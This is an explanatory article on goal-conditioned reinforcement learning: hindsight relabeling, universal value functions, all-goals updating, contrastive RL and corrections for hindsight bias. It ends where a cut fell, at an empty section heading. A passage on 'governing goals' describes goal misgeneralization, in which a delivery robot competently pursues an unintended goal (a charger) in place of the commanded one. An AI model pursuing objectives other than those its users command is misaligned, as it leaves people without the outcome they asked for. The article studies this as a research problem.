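# Hindsight relabeling and imagined goals: training agents to pursue any goal they are given

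## What it means to train an agent on many goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. In its standard form, the program learns to do one thing, such as win a particular game. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the program receives a goal along with its view of the situation, and a single trained program must handle any goal a user might enter. Much of this training relies on two techniques. Hindsight relabeling trains the program on a failed attempt as though the outcome it reached had been the goal, and imagined-goal methods have the program generate goals to practise. A delivery robot in a building with four rooms can illustrate the few terms that both techniques depend on.

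### Agents, rewards and values

The robot is the *agent*. The *state* s is the condition of the building and everything in it at a given moment, including the robot's position and the parcel on its tray. The robot takes an *action* a, such as moving one metre forward or making a quarter turn, which changes the state to s′. After each action, the robot receives a number r, called the *reward*. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, for example when the robot reaches a desk or after a fixed number of steps. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

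Later rewards usually count for less. Training maximizes a sum called the *return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 on arrival. Arriving after 15 steps gives a return of 0.99¹⁵, about 0.86, and arriving after 17 steps gives about 0.84. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route even though the reward itself doesn't depend on speed.

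A *value function* V(s) is the return to expect from state s under a given policy. Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is fixed as a. An accurate Q for the best policy is enough to act on, because the robot only has to take the action with the highest Q in each state. Q-learning, an algorithm behind much of the work on goals, builds up such a function one step at a time. After action a has taken the robot from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s,a) part of the way toward

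r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next.

### The goal as an input

If parcels go to different rooms on different days, one could train four robots or give a single robot a *goal-conditioned policy* π(a|s,g), a rule for choosing actions that takes the current state s and a goal g as input. Its value function Q(s,a,g) is the expected return, scored by goal g, after action a in state s. The *goal space* is the set of goals that a user can give the agent. Blier and Ollivier (2021) explain in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that one can treat the pair (s,g) as a single state in which g stays fixed for the whole episode, so ordinary Q-learning applies unchanged.

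Training also needs a way to check whether the robot has reached its goal g. This is usually done with a function φ that maps each state to the goal it satisfies. The state s includes the robot's coordinates, battery charge and wheel speeds, as well as the position of every door, but φ(s) keeps only the coordinates. The reward is 1 if φ(s) is within a small distance ε of g, and 0 otherwise.

A reward of this kind, which stays the same at almost every step and changes only when the agent reaches the goal, is a *sparse reward*. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used a variant that gives −1 for every step until the agent arrives. With a sparse reward, nobody has to score partial progress, which is easy to get wrong. For example, a robot rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to a desk in the next room would stay pressed against the wall between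 the rooms if the door were at the far end. But with a sparse reward, a robot that never arrives learns almost nothing. Blier and Ollivier calculate that in a continuous and noisy environment, the chance of coming within ε of a particular goal shrinks like εⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions. Halving ε cuts the chance to a quarter on a floor plan, which has two dimensions, and to one sixty-fourth in six dimensions. In their experiment, goal-conditioned Q-learning without relabeling no longer learned at n = 6.

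*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) describes two common interpretations of Q(s,a,g) with a sparse reward. The value can represent distance, meaning the number of steps the policy needs to reach g, or a scaled probability of reaching g at all. The distance interpretation is enough in a building where nothing happens by chance. If doors sometimes stick, the value depends on both distance and probability, so the value alone can't distinguish a long, safe route from a short, risky one. For example, 0.86 could mean certain arrival in 15 steps or an 86% chance of arriving at once.

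Andrychowicz and colleagues define a goal as any yes-or-no test on the state, so a goal can be "the parcel is on a desk" as well as a location. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, allow any reward function as a goal and point out that one state often satisfies several goals. For example, a robot parked at the charger in room 2 has achieved both "be in room 2" and "be at a charger", and a map φ that returns a single goal per state cannot represent both. Murphy separates multi-goal learning from multi-task learning, in which how the environment works may change as well as the reward. Sending the robot to room 4 only gives it a new goal, but it has a new task if it is moved to a building with ramps and lifts.

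### Why the goal can change after the fact

Suppose the robot sets out for room 4, takes the wrong door and ends up in room 2. The log of the run lists the state, action and next state at each step. The goal was an input to the policy, so it influenced which actions the robot chose, but it didn't affect what those actions did. A forward command moves the robot the same way whatever its destination. The method of Andrychowicz and colleagues relies on this fact. It replaces "room 4" with "room 2" in the log and recomputes the rewards. The new log is an accurate record of what those actions lead to for a robot bound for room 2, and a run that originally received no reward now ends with a reward of 1.

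The actions in the log are still not the ones the policy would have chosen if its input had been "room 2", so learning from them requires an *off-policy* method. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) defines the term by distinguishing the behaviour policy, which generates the experience, from the target policy, which the algorithm is learning about. On-policy methods require the two policies to be the same. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the best next action according to the current estimates, regardless of what the robot did next.

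Swapping the goal works only if the trainer can compute the reward for any goal, including goals that nobody had in mind during the run. The goal must also not change the effects of the robot's actions. If the robot showed its destination on a screen, and staff held doors open for parcels to room 4, the same forward command would have different effects under different goals, and the rewritten log would be false. A subtler problem arises when the outcome depends partly on luck and the trainer picks the substitute goal *because* the robot happened to reach it. Kaelbling's original scheme avoids this problem because it updates every goal regardless of where the run ended.

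### From Kaelbling to universal value functions

Goal inputs are older than that scheme. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) traces them to work on selective attention that Schmidhuber and Huber published in 1990 and 1991. Their learner received extra input patterns that specified which task to perform, but the work did not use relabeling.

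Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced DG-learning, short for distance to goal, for problems in which the goal keeps changing. The algorithm uses no rewards. It keeps a table DG(s,a,g) of the expected number of steps from state s to goal g when the first action is a, and after each move it shifts the entry toward 1 plus the smallest entry for the same goal from the next state. The goal does not affect where an action leads. It matters "only for bookkeeping purposes", as Kaelbling wrote in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper that gives a taskable delivery robot as the common case. One move can therefore update the estimates for every goal. If the robot rolls east through a doorway to a spot 4 steps from the mail desk and 9 from the laboratory, its entries for "east" shift toward 5 and 10, whichever of the two it was heading for.

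Updating the values for other goals helps the agent only when its goal changes. In that setting, Kaelbling reported that DG-learning needed an order of magnitude less data than ordinary Q-learning. The drawback is the size of the table, which has an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. A floor of 1,000 squares with four moves needs four million entries if any square can be the goal.

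Horde applied the idea to a physical robot. Sutton and colleagues ran many small learners, which they called demons, on one stream of sensor data, each with its own policy and reward. In one experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 time steps, choosing among turning left, turning right and stopping. Eight demons learned from this data, each to maximize a different sensor reading, and all eight learned near-optimal policies even though the robot had followed none of them during training. A single demon in control of the robot needed about 25,000 steps to reach similar skill, so training the eight together made a modest saving, using half the experience of eight separate runs. The saving could be larger if thousands more demons learned from the same 100,000 steps, but the experiment did not test this with control policies.

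Horde needs a separate demon for every goal and cannot handle a goal without one. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the collection with one function, V(s,g;θ) or Q(s,a,g;θ), whose parameters θ are shared across all goals. Nearby goals tend to have similar values, just as nearby states do, so a neural network that takes the goal as an input can estimate values for goals on which it never trained. In one test, they trained the network on correct values for goals in three rooms of a four-room grid, then gave it goals in the fourth. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100%, the resulting policy scored 24%, give or take 8. It was likely to reach the goal, but by a route much worse than the best one. In a different grid world, with training goals drawn at random from the whole space, the network did much better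 on the goals left out. Generalizing to goals that lie among the training goals is evidently easier than generalizing to a region that contains none.

For about a decade, most researchers followed the single-network design and updated each step for only one or a few goals, because relabeling takes more computation as the number of goals grows. Matthews and colleagues have now brought back all-goals updating with a network that takes only the state as input and outputs values for every goal at once. On a version of the survival game Craftax with 512 goals, it trained 34% slower than single-goal learning, while relabeling every step 512 times was 264 times slower again. The network made progress on hard goals that the standard methods rarely reached, but it often did worse on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to the network having to compute answers for all 512 goals when it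 needs only one. Using it as a teacher for an ordinary goal-conditioned network removed most of that weakness. The all-goals network also needs a finite list of goals fixed in advance, so it loses the ability Schaul and colleagues had gained to handle goals that are not on any list.

### Commanded, relabeled and governing goals

*Retargetable competence* is skill that can be directed at a different objective by changing only the goal input. The robot has it to the extent that it can deliver competently to room 3 when someone changes the goal from "room 4" to "room 3" and leaves every learned parameter unchanged. Most of what the robot has learned, such as how to steer and where the doors are, carries over between errands. The 24% in the fourth room is an early measurement of how far this skill extends.

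An agent's "goal" can mean more than one thing. The *commanded goal* is the one given to the agent while it acts. On the failed run it was room 4, and it influenced every turn the robot made. The *relabeled goal*, here room 2, replaces the commanded goal in the stored experience afterwards. It had no effect on that run and affects only what the policy later learns from it. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, distinguish the two because a method that only imitates relabeled runs discards the information that these actions were a poor way to reach room 4.

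The *governing goal* is the outcome that the agent's behaviour actually serves, whatever anyone commanded. It often matches the commanded goal, or nearly does, but training does not guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues assume the two match when they describe the goal sampled before a run as what the agent "intended to achieve". Suppose the delivery desk stands beside a charger in all four rooms. Every arrival at a desk logged during training is then also an arrival at a charger, so relabeling cannot separate the two. If someone later moves the charger in room 3 to the opposite corner and commands the robot to go to that room's desk, the robot may drive smoothly to the charger instead. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. No variable in the robot's software holds the governing goal, so an observer has to infer it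 from behaviour, and can do so only in situations where the candidate goals would take the robot to different places.

This robot is still retargetable, since it goes to the charger in whichever room it is commanded to enter. The goal input determines the room but not what the robot does there. We can therefore ask two questions about an agent trained on many goals, and a good answer to one does not settle the other. How wide a range of objectives can it serve when only its goal input changes? And what determines which objective it serves?

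## Relabeling failed attempts with the outcomes they reached

Changing the goal in one robot's log from "room 4" to "room 2" is easy, but using relabeling to train agents requires deciding which outcomes to substitute, how often, and how much of the original record to keep. Andrychowicz and colleagues made these choices in hindsight experience replay (HER), published in 2017, and most later work started from them. In 2026, Matthews and colleagues still described HER as the ubiquitous relabeling method for tasks that end in plain success or failure.

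### How hindsight experience replay works

Besides an off-policy algorithm and a reward function that covers every goal, HER needs a strategy for choosing substitute goals and a *replay buffer*, a large store of past steps from which the algorithm draws its training examples. Training repeats this loop:

1. Pick a goal g and a starting state.
2. Run an episode. At each step the policy receives the current state together with g, and some random variation in its actions makes it try new things.
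3. Afterwards, go back through the episode. For each step, compute the reward for g and store the state, action, reward and next state with g attached.
4. For the same step, get one or more substitute goals from the strategy. For each substitute g′, compute the reward again and store another copy of the step with g′ attached.
5. Draw random batches from the buffer, update the networks on them, and start again.

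Everything except item 4 is ordinary experience replay. The learning algorithm treats the relabeled copies like any other experience.

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the method with a puzzle. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a target string. A flip earns 0 if it produces the target and −1 otherwise. Suppose the string has three bits and starts at 000, and the goal is 111. The agent flips the first bit, then the second, then the first again.

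| Step | Bit flipped | New state | Reward if the goal is 111 | Reward if the goal is 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | second | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | first | 010 | −1 | 0 |

Every step gets the same penalty when the goal is 111, but relabeling the goal as 010 turns the last step into an example of success, in which flipping the first bit of 110 reaches the goal. Q-learning then passes this information back to the earlier steps. If the episode ends when it reaches the goal, the value of step 3 is 0, the value of step 2 is −1, and with γ = 0.98 the value of step 1 is −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98.

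The run took three flips to get from 000 to 010, which is only one flip away. An algorithm that copied the run would learn the three-flip route. Q-learning can learn the shorter one, because once another run flips the second bit of 000 and reaches 010 directly, that action gets a value of 0, which is higher than −1.98.

### What the 2017 experiments found

A string of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so as n grows, random flipping soon stops finding the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues allowed n flips per episode, drew the start and target strings at random, and trained a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table). The network solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits (8,192 strings) without relabeling and up to 50 bits (about 10¹⁵ strings) with it. Training could visit only a tiny fraction of those 10¹⁵ strings, so the network must have generalized to goals it had never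 seen. Generalizing is fairly easy in this puzzle because the right move is always to flip a bit that differs from the target.

The harder tests used a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Each goal was a target position for an object, so relabeling replaced the target with the place where the object ended up. In *pushing*, the arm had to move a box across a table with its fingers locked. In *sliding*, it had to hit a puck so that the puck came to rest at a target beyond the arm's reach. In *pick-and-place*, it had to grasp a box and move it to a target in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. The learning algorithm was DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous movements that trains a *critic* to estimate Q and an *actor* to choose actions with high estimated Q.

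DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states led to some progress on sliding but none on the other two tasks. With the best version of HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

Relabeling can only use outcomes that occur, though. If the gripper never touches the box, the box ends where it began, and every relabeled step earns a reward of 0 no matter what the arm did. A similar problem seems to have affected the pick-and-place task. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train an agent on it until they started half of the episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found that they did not need the recorded state if some of the targets lay on the table.

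Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried *shaped* rewards, which give credit for partial progress. With o and o′ as the object's positions before and after an action, the reward was λ|g − o|ᵖ − |g − o′|ᵖ, with λ set to 0 or 1 and p to 1 or 2. Setting λ = 0 penalizes distance from the target, and setting λ = 1 rewards getting closer. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task with any of these rewards. They offer two explanations. The shaped reward measures something different from success, which depends only on where the object finishes. It also penalizes an arm that knocks the box the wrong way, and some of their agents learned not to touch the box. The result covers only simple distance-based rewards. They grant that a good enough shaped reward exists for every task, but they argue that finding one can take as much expertise as programming the movement by hand.

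In another test, the target stayed the same in every episode. HER still beat plain DDPG by a wide margin, because relabeling gave the agent a variety of goals to learn from. Learning was even faster when the target varied between episodes, so Andrychowicz and colleagues advised training on many goals even if the user cares about only one.

Finally, they ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm, with a separate network estimating the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. It had trained on exact positions from the simulator, so small errors in the camera estimates caused it to fail. After they retrained it in simulation with random noise of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. Ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but they show that a skill learned from relabeled simulation data can work on hardware.

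More recent tests find a smaller benefit when practice is limited. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared DDPG with and without HER on a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Relabeling raised the success rate from 3.8% to 15.3% on pick-and-place, from 7.0% to 10.2% on pushing, and from 0% to 23.4% on a reaching task for a robot hand. These rates are far below the near-perfect results of Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), probably in large part because the agents had less practice. An epoch of training lasted 2,000 steps in *GCHR* and 800 whole episodes in the 2017 experiments.

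Lei and colleagues argue that relabeling alone leaves much of the experience unused, because a relabeled run teaches the policy about places the run visited but offers little guidance toward the commanded goal it missed. Their method pulls the policy for the commanded goal toward the average of what it would do for goals visited along the same run, on the theory that reachable places are often on the way to places the agent can't reach yet. A second, less important term has the policy imitate relabeled runs. Together the two terms raised the success rates to 35.4%, 60.5% and 75.5%. The supporting theory assumes that all states satisfying a goal are about equally good starting points for the next one. That is reasonable if the states differ only in which way a robot faces in a corridor where it can turn round, but less so if the robot has a flat battery in one of them.

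### Which goals to substitute, and how many

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four strategies. Step 2 of the three-bit run, which turned 100 into 110, shows how they differ:

- *Final* uses the outcome at the end of the episode, which here is 010.
- *Future* draws k outcomes at random from later in the same episode, so the substitute could be 110 or 010.
- *Episode* draws k outcomes from anywhere in the episode, so it could also choose 100, which the agent had already left.
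- *Random* draws k outcomes from everything the agent has encountered in training, such as 001 from some other run.

Random did worst. The other three nearly solved pushing and pick-and-place at every value of k, but only future nearly solved sliding, and it did best with k at 4 or 8. Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded that the most valuable substitute goals are outcomes the agent is about to reach. A possible reason, seen in the three-bit run, is that future can relabel each of the three steps with the string that step produced, earning it a 0, whereas final can do this only for the last step.

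The value of k also determines what share of the buffer is original data. At k = 4, one stored step in five keeps its commanded goal, and at k = 8, one in nine. Performance fell when k went above 8, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed to the shortage of original data. The agent needs this data because substitute goals come only from places it already goes, while a user may command it to go somewhere else. The original data also records failures, without which an action whose outcome was partly luck can look better than it is, an error known as hindsight bias.

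These settings don't suit every environment. Matthews and colleagues tested a range of relabeling recipes on a simplified version of the survival game Craftax. The best recipe used two substitute goals for each stretch of play, one that the agent had achieved and one chosen at random. A Craftax agent satisfies many goals at every step, so examples of success are plentiful, and examples of failure may well be more useful there than in tabletop robot tasks. A generative model can also produce substitute goals, so they don't have to be real outcomes.

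### Updating every goal at once

Trainers ration substitutes because every extra copy of a step costs computation. Matthews and colleagues removed the need to choose with LEO (Learning Everything all at Once), the all-goals network described earlier. Its output is a table with one row per goal and one column per action. After a step from s to s′, the trainer computes a reward r_g for each goal g, and the entry Q_g(s,a) in every row moves toward

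r_g + γ · max over a′ of Q_g(s′,a′).

This is the usual Q-learning update applied to all rows in one pass, which makes it much faster than relabeling. The update does not depend on the commanded goal, which only determines the row from which the agent picks its actions. LEO therefore learns from actions that were often chosen for a different goal, and its values frequently diverged until Matthews and colleagues restricted them to between 0 and 1.

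Matthews and colleagues tested LEO on CraftaxGC, a benchmark of 512 goals that they built from Craftax. The game generates a new world for every episode, so asking an agent to return to an exact earlier state makes no sense. Each goal is instead a condition that many states can satisfy, such as holding five pieces of wood, standing beside a furnace, owning a diamond pickaxe or reaching a certain dungeon level. A simpler version of the game has 136 goals.

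LEO's advantage depends on the number of goals. In the simpler game, LEO did worse than Q-learning with HER. PPO, a common on-policy algorithm that learns only about the commanded goal, did fairly well. In the full game, relabeling helped Q-learning only marginally, and LEO did much better. Matthews and colleagues then trained agents on random subsets of the 512 goals. PPO's average success fell steadily as the set grew, while LEO's stopped falling at around 150 goals. A larger set helped with some goals. For example, agents became more likely to make a stone pickaxe when they had more goals to practise, apparently because the easier ones worked as stepping stones.

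Dual LEO, the teacher arrangement that removed most of LEO's weakness on easy goals, trains an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside LEO on the same experience. In the Q-learning version, the agent chooses actions using a weighted sum of the two networks' values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO and 0.7 on the ordinary network. At first, the ordinary network's training data contains no successful attempts at a hard goal, so its values for that goal are close to zero and LEO's rough estimates determine the agent's actions. When these actions produce a few successes, the ordinary network learns from them, and its values grow until they largely determine the agent's actions instead.

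Matthews and colleagues observed this with the goal of holding one piece of coal. The LEO part of the pair learned the goal early but ended up performing badly, while the ordinary part learned it later and well. An ordinary network trained alone never learned it. Dual LEO with PPO as the second learner had the best final scores in both games.

Even so, most of the harder goals remained out of reach. After a billion steps in the full game, the Q-learning version of Dual LEO made a stone pickaxe on 87% of attempts, collected a piece of coal on 57% and reached the first dungeon level below the surface on 20%. Its success rate was zero for iron tools and all deeper levels. Updating every goal lets the agent learn from everything it happens to reach, but provides no examples of success for goals it never reaches even by accident.

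The method also doesn't suit continuous goals and movements well. Matthews and colleagues tested it on mazes where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a given point, and to do so they represented the floor as a grid of possible targets. LEO beat the alternatives in the smaller maze and roughly tied with the best of them in the larger one, but training the all-goals actor cut LEO's speed by about 70%.

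### Reached states as positive examples

HER passes its relabeled steps to a separate learning algorithm, which needs a reward function and estimates values one step at a time. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that relabeling can be "a standalone RL algorithm" with no reward function.

Contrastive RL starts with a stored state s and action a. It samples a later state from the same run as a *positive example*, an outcome that really followed. The number of steps ahead is random, and each additional step multiplies the probability by γ. A future state from an unrelated part of the data serves as a *negative example*. A critic f(s,a,g) learns to give high scores to real futures and low scores to random ones.

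This simple classifier turns out to contain a value function. When positives and negatives are equally common, the best possible critic is

f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ],

where p(g|s,a) is the chance of drawing g as a future of this state and action, and p(g) is the chance of drawing it as a future of a random step. Because the draw favours near futures by exactly the discount factor, p(g|s,a) equals (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the chances of being at g after each number of steps. That is a Q-value for a reward paid whenever the agent is at the goal. The other term, p(g), is the same for every action, so the policy can ignore it and pick the action with the highest f.

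Suppose the mail desk makes up 2% of all the future states in the delivery robot's log, but 10% of those that follow a left turn at one corner and 1% of those that follow a right turn. The critic's score is log 5, or about 1.6, for turning left and log 0.5, or about −0.7, for turning right, so a robot bound for the mail desk should turn left. Learning these scores doesn't require anyone to define a reward or decide how close to the desk counts as arriving.

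The method also trains the critic on many goals for each step with little extra computation. One network converts the state and action into a list of numbers, another does the same for the goal, and the critic compares the two lists. In a batch of 256 steps, the future of each step can serve as a negative example for the other 255.

The theory has some gaps. Because the log mixes runs with different commanded goals, the critic estimates how likely the robot is to reach g across its usual mix of errands, which can differ from how likely it is to reach g when trying to. To prove that the policy improves, Eysenbach and colleagues had to discard runs whose actions would have been much more or much less likely if the agent had been aiming for the place it reached. This filter sometimes made results worse, so they left it out of their main experiments. The method also requires each state to correspond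 to one goal, so it can't directly handle goals like those in CraftaxGC, where one state satisfies many at once.

In the experiments, contrastive RL beat an actor-critic algorithm with HER on most tasks. When the input was positions, it was the only method to solve the hardest manipulation task, moving an object from one bin to another. When the input was camera images, its success rate on that task and on a pushing task stayed below 50%, but the competing methods made no progress on either. A method that modelled future states directly did better than contrastive RL at walking a four-legged robot through a maze, where a goal was just a pair of coordinates.

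With contrastive RL, commanding a single goal can also work better than commanding many, contrary to the 2017 advice. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) trained agents on three robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze, commanding the same difficult goal in every episode. Random actions never reached the goal in 600,000 episodes on any of the arm tasks. The single-goal agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 to 15,895 attempts, depending on the task, and eventually succeeded more often than agents that practised on a hand-picked range of easy, medium and hard goals. Early in training, the single-goal agents learned to move the gripper, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up, although nobody had set these as goals.

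The two findings conflict only over which goals to command while collecting experience, since training on varied goals helped in both studies. Liu and colleagues commanded a single hard goal, but they trained the actor on many goals drawn from the resulting experience, and results got worse when they trained it on the hard goal alone. The algorithm matters too, because an actor-critic method with HER rarely reached the hard goal when they commanded only that goal. They can't fully explain why their own approach explores so well, but it stopped working when they replaced the two-list critic with a single network, which suggests that the learned lists somehow drive the exploration.

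### Very deep networks

Most reinforcement learning uses networks of two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive RL networks with up to 1,024 layers. They kept training stable with techniques from other fields, including shortcut connections that let each block of layers make a small correction to its input instead of replacing it. They scored the agent by how many of an episode's 1,000 steps it spent near its goal.

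| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The largest relative gains come from tasks on which the small network scored close to zero. The humanoid's score in the big maze rose about a thousandfold, yet it still spent only 6% of its time near the goal. The change on open ground is more impressive. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself toward the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. Scores often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers for the four-legged robot in the big maze. In the U-shaped maze, the humanoid kept improving up to 1,024 layers, and at 256 it learned to vault over the wall.

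Wang and colleagues tested whether deep networks do better because they collect better experience or because they learn more from it. They had one network gather all the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the data came from a deep network, but both did poorly when it came from a shallow network. Depth therefore improves exploration and learning, and the agent needs both to do well.

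By contrast, two actor-critic algorithms with HER gained nothing from more than four layers, and sometimes got worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contrastive method scales because it learns by classification, as language models do, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. The contrastive method's gains also mostly disappeared when the agent had to learn from a fixed set of old data. In two of three such tests, performance dropped sharply between 4 and 64 layers. Training time also rose with depth, from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024 in the U-shaped maze.

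In one experiment, they trained the four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze using only starting points and goals at most 3 units apart, then gave it goals 4 to 6 units away. A 4-layer network reached only the nearest of these goals, but a 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest. Doing so required it to join short trips from training into a longer one that it had never practised.

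## Checking whether relabeling teaches a false lesson

Each relabeled log is accurate, but a large set of them can be misleading when outcomes depend partly on luck. This hindsight bias arises because the set includes the lucky results and leaves out the unlucky ones. Policies that simply imitate relabeled runs have a separate problem, which can arise even when luck plays no part.

### An action that always seems to work

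Blier and Ollivier demonstrate hindsight bias with a deliberately bad action, which sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the run. Relabeling turns every use of this action into a success, because the state where the agent froze becomes the goal.

Suppose the delivery building has ten rooms and a faulty lift that drops the robot in a random room and then breaks down. The robot takes the lift 100 times. HER, with four substitutes per step, stores each ride once with its commanded goal and four times with the room where the robot ended up. These are the copies that have room 3 as their goal:

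| Source of the goal | Copies | Copies that ended in room 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | 10 | 1 |
| Relabeled | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 41 |

The lift reaches room 3 on 10% of rides but in 82% of the copies. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a single reward of 1 on arrival, Q-learning gives the lift a value of 0.9 × 0.82, or about 0.74, instead of the true 0.09. A sure route of five steps is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the robot takes the lift and fails nine times out of ten. It would prefer the lift to any sure route of three steps or more, though with accurate values it would do so only if the sure route took at least 23 steps.

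The example assumes that all ten rooms are equally common as commanded goals, that the robot takes the lift equally often whatever its goal, that the ride lasts one step, and that every substitute goal comes from after the ride. Blier and Ollivier reward every step spent at the goal, which would multiply all three values by ten without changing the robot's choice.

The error grows with the number of rooms. With 1,000 rooms, the true chance of reaching a given one falls to 0.1%, but the share of successes in the data stays just above 80%, because four in five copies are relabeled and every relabeled copy is a success.

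Blier and Ollivier prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers any environment with a finite number of states and an added freeze action, provided that exploration visits every state and tries every action for every goal. If HER settles on stable values, it overestimates the value of the freeze action for every goal and in every state where the agent can still move.

They also tested the freeze action in a simulated four-dimensional space, where each move shifted the agent along one dimension with some random noise. HER learned to take it every time, while Q-learning without relabeling learned to reach its goals. When they removed the freeze action, HER learned faster than the other methods, even though every move was still noisy. HER can evidently handle a little randomness, but relabeling does serious damage when a risky action looks better than the safer alternative.

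### Why the bias disappears when nothing is left to chance

A second theorem covers deterministic environments, in which the current state and action determine the next state. If the agent can get from any state to any other, and its exploration sometimes tries every action, HER is unbiased, meaning that its average update is a correct Q-learning update. If the number of states is also finite, HER can settle only on the true values.

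Q-learning estimates Q(s,a,g) by averaging over the states that follow action a in state s, so those states must appear in the training data in their true proportions. Relabeling attaches goal g to a step only if the run later reached g, so next states that lead to g appear too often. This can't happen in a deterministic environment, where only one state can follow a given state and action. Relabeling still affects how often the algorithm trains on each combination of state, action and goal, but it doesn't bias the estimates of Q.

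This helps explain why HER works so well on simulated robot arms, most of which are deterministic. However, the theorem is about the values HER eventually converges to, not how quickly it converges. It also assumes that the agent observes everything that matters. For example, a door on a timer is deterministic, but it seems to open at random to a robot that can't see the timer.

### Correcting the values

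*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes the error as survivorship bias and corrects it with *importance weights*, which make over-represented examples count for less. Its network takes two goals as input: the commanded goal, which steers the agent, and the reward goal, which is used to compute the reward. Only the reward goal comes from relabeling.

Weights alone can't repair the lift data, because none of the relabeled copies for room 3 show the robot ending up anywhere else. Schramm and colleagues therefore mix in goals drawn at random. If half of the goals are random, the weight on each copy is

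p / (½p + ½p′),

where p is the chance of reaching the goal as judged before the ride, and p′ is the chance as judged after it. For room 3, p is 0.1, while p′ is 1 if the robot landed there and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the trainer makes one relabeled copy and one random-goal copy of each of the 100 rides. Twenty copies have room 3 as their goal. Eleven of them are successes, with a weight of 2/11 each, and nine are failures, with a weight of 2 each. The successes' weights add up to 2 and the failures' to 18, which gives the correct success rate of 10%.

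In practice, a second output of the network has to estimate these chances, and extreme weights make learning unstable. Schramm and colleagues got the best results when they kept the weights between about 0.77 and 1.3, which leaves some of the bias uncorrected. In the lift example, those limits would leave the estimated chance at 42%. The lift's value would then be 0.38, which is still too high but no longer higher than the value of the five-step route.

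Experiments compared USHER with HER on several tasks that involve chance. In a grid with a short path and a longer, safe one, the robot trained with HER took the short path, which had a 75% chance of disabling it. A simulated car trained with HER learned to drive through a red light, while one trained with USHER learned to wait. On a simulated robot that throws a ball in unpredictable wind, USHER succeeded 75% of the time and HER 55%. A wheeled robot trained with HER kept driving into an obstacle that sometimes blocked the shorter route, while one trained with USHER hit it once and then went around. On the physical version of that robot, USHER succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and HER in 4, but that is too few trials to show much by themselves. USHER matched HER on deterministic robot-arm tasks, where the correction isn't needed.

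These tests also show how to detect hindsight bias during training. When the bias is present, the network predicts a higher value at the start of a run than the return the agent then earns. In the car task, this gap widened as Schramm and colleagues added noise. Success rates can look good at first despite the bias, as on the throwing task, where HER kept pace with USHER for a while before the bias held it back.

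Blier and Ollivier's δ-DQN never uses a relabeled goal to judge what an action leads to. In its simplest form, each step triggers two updates. One adds a fixed amount to the value of the goal that the current state satisfies. The other picks a goal at random, independently of the run, and moves that goal's value toward the discounted value of the best next action, with no reward added. Lucky next states therefore appear in these updates only as often as they actually occur. All-goals updating avoids the bias for a similar reason.

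Some methods with similar names solve a different problem. *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) adds up rewards over several relabeled steps to speed up learning. The bias it reduces arises because the current policy might not have chosen the later actions in those steps, which can happen in a deterministic environment.

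### What a policy learns by imitating relabeled runs

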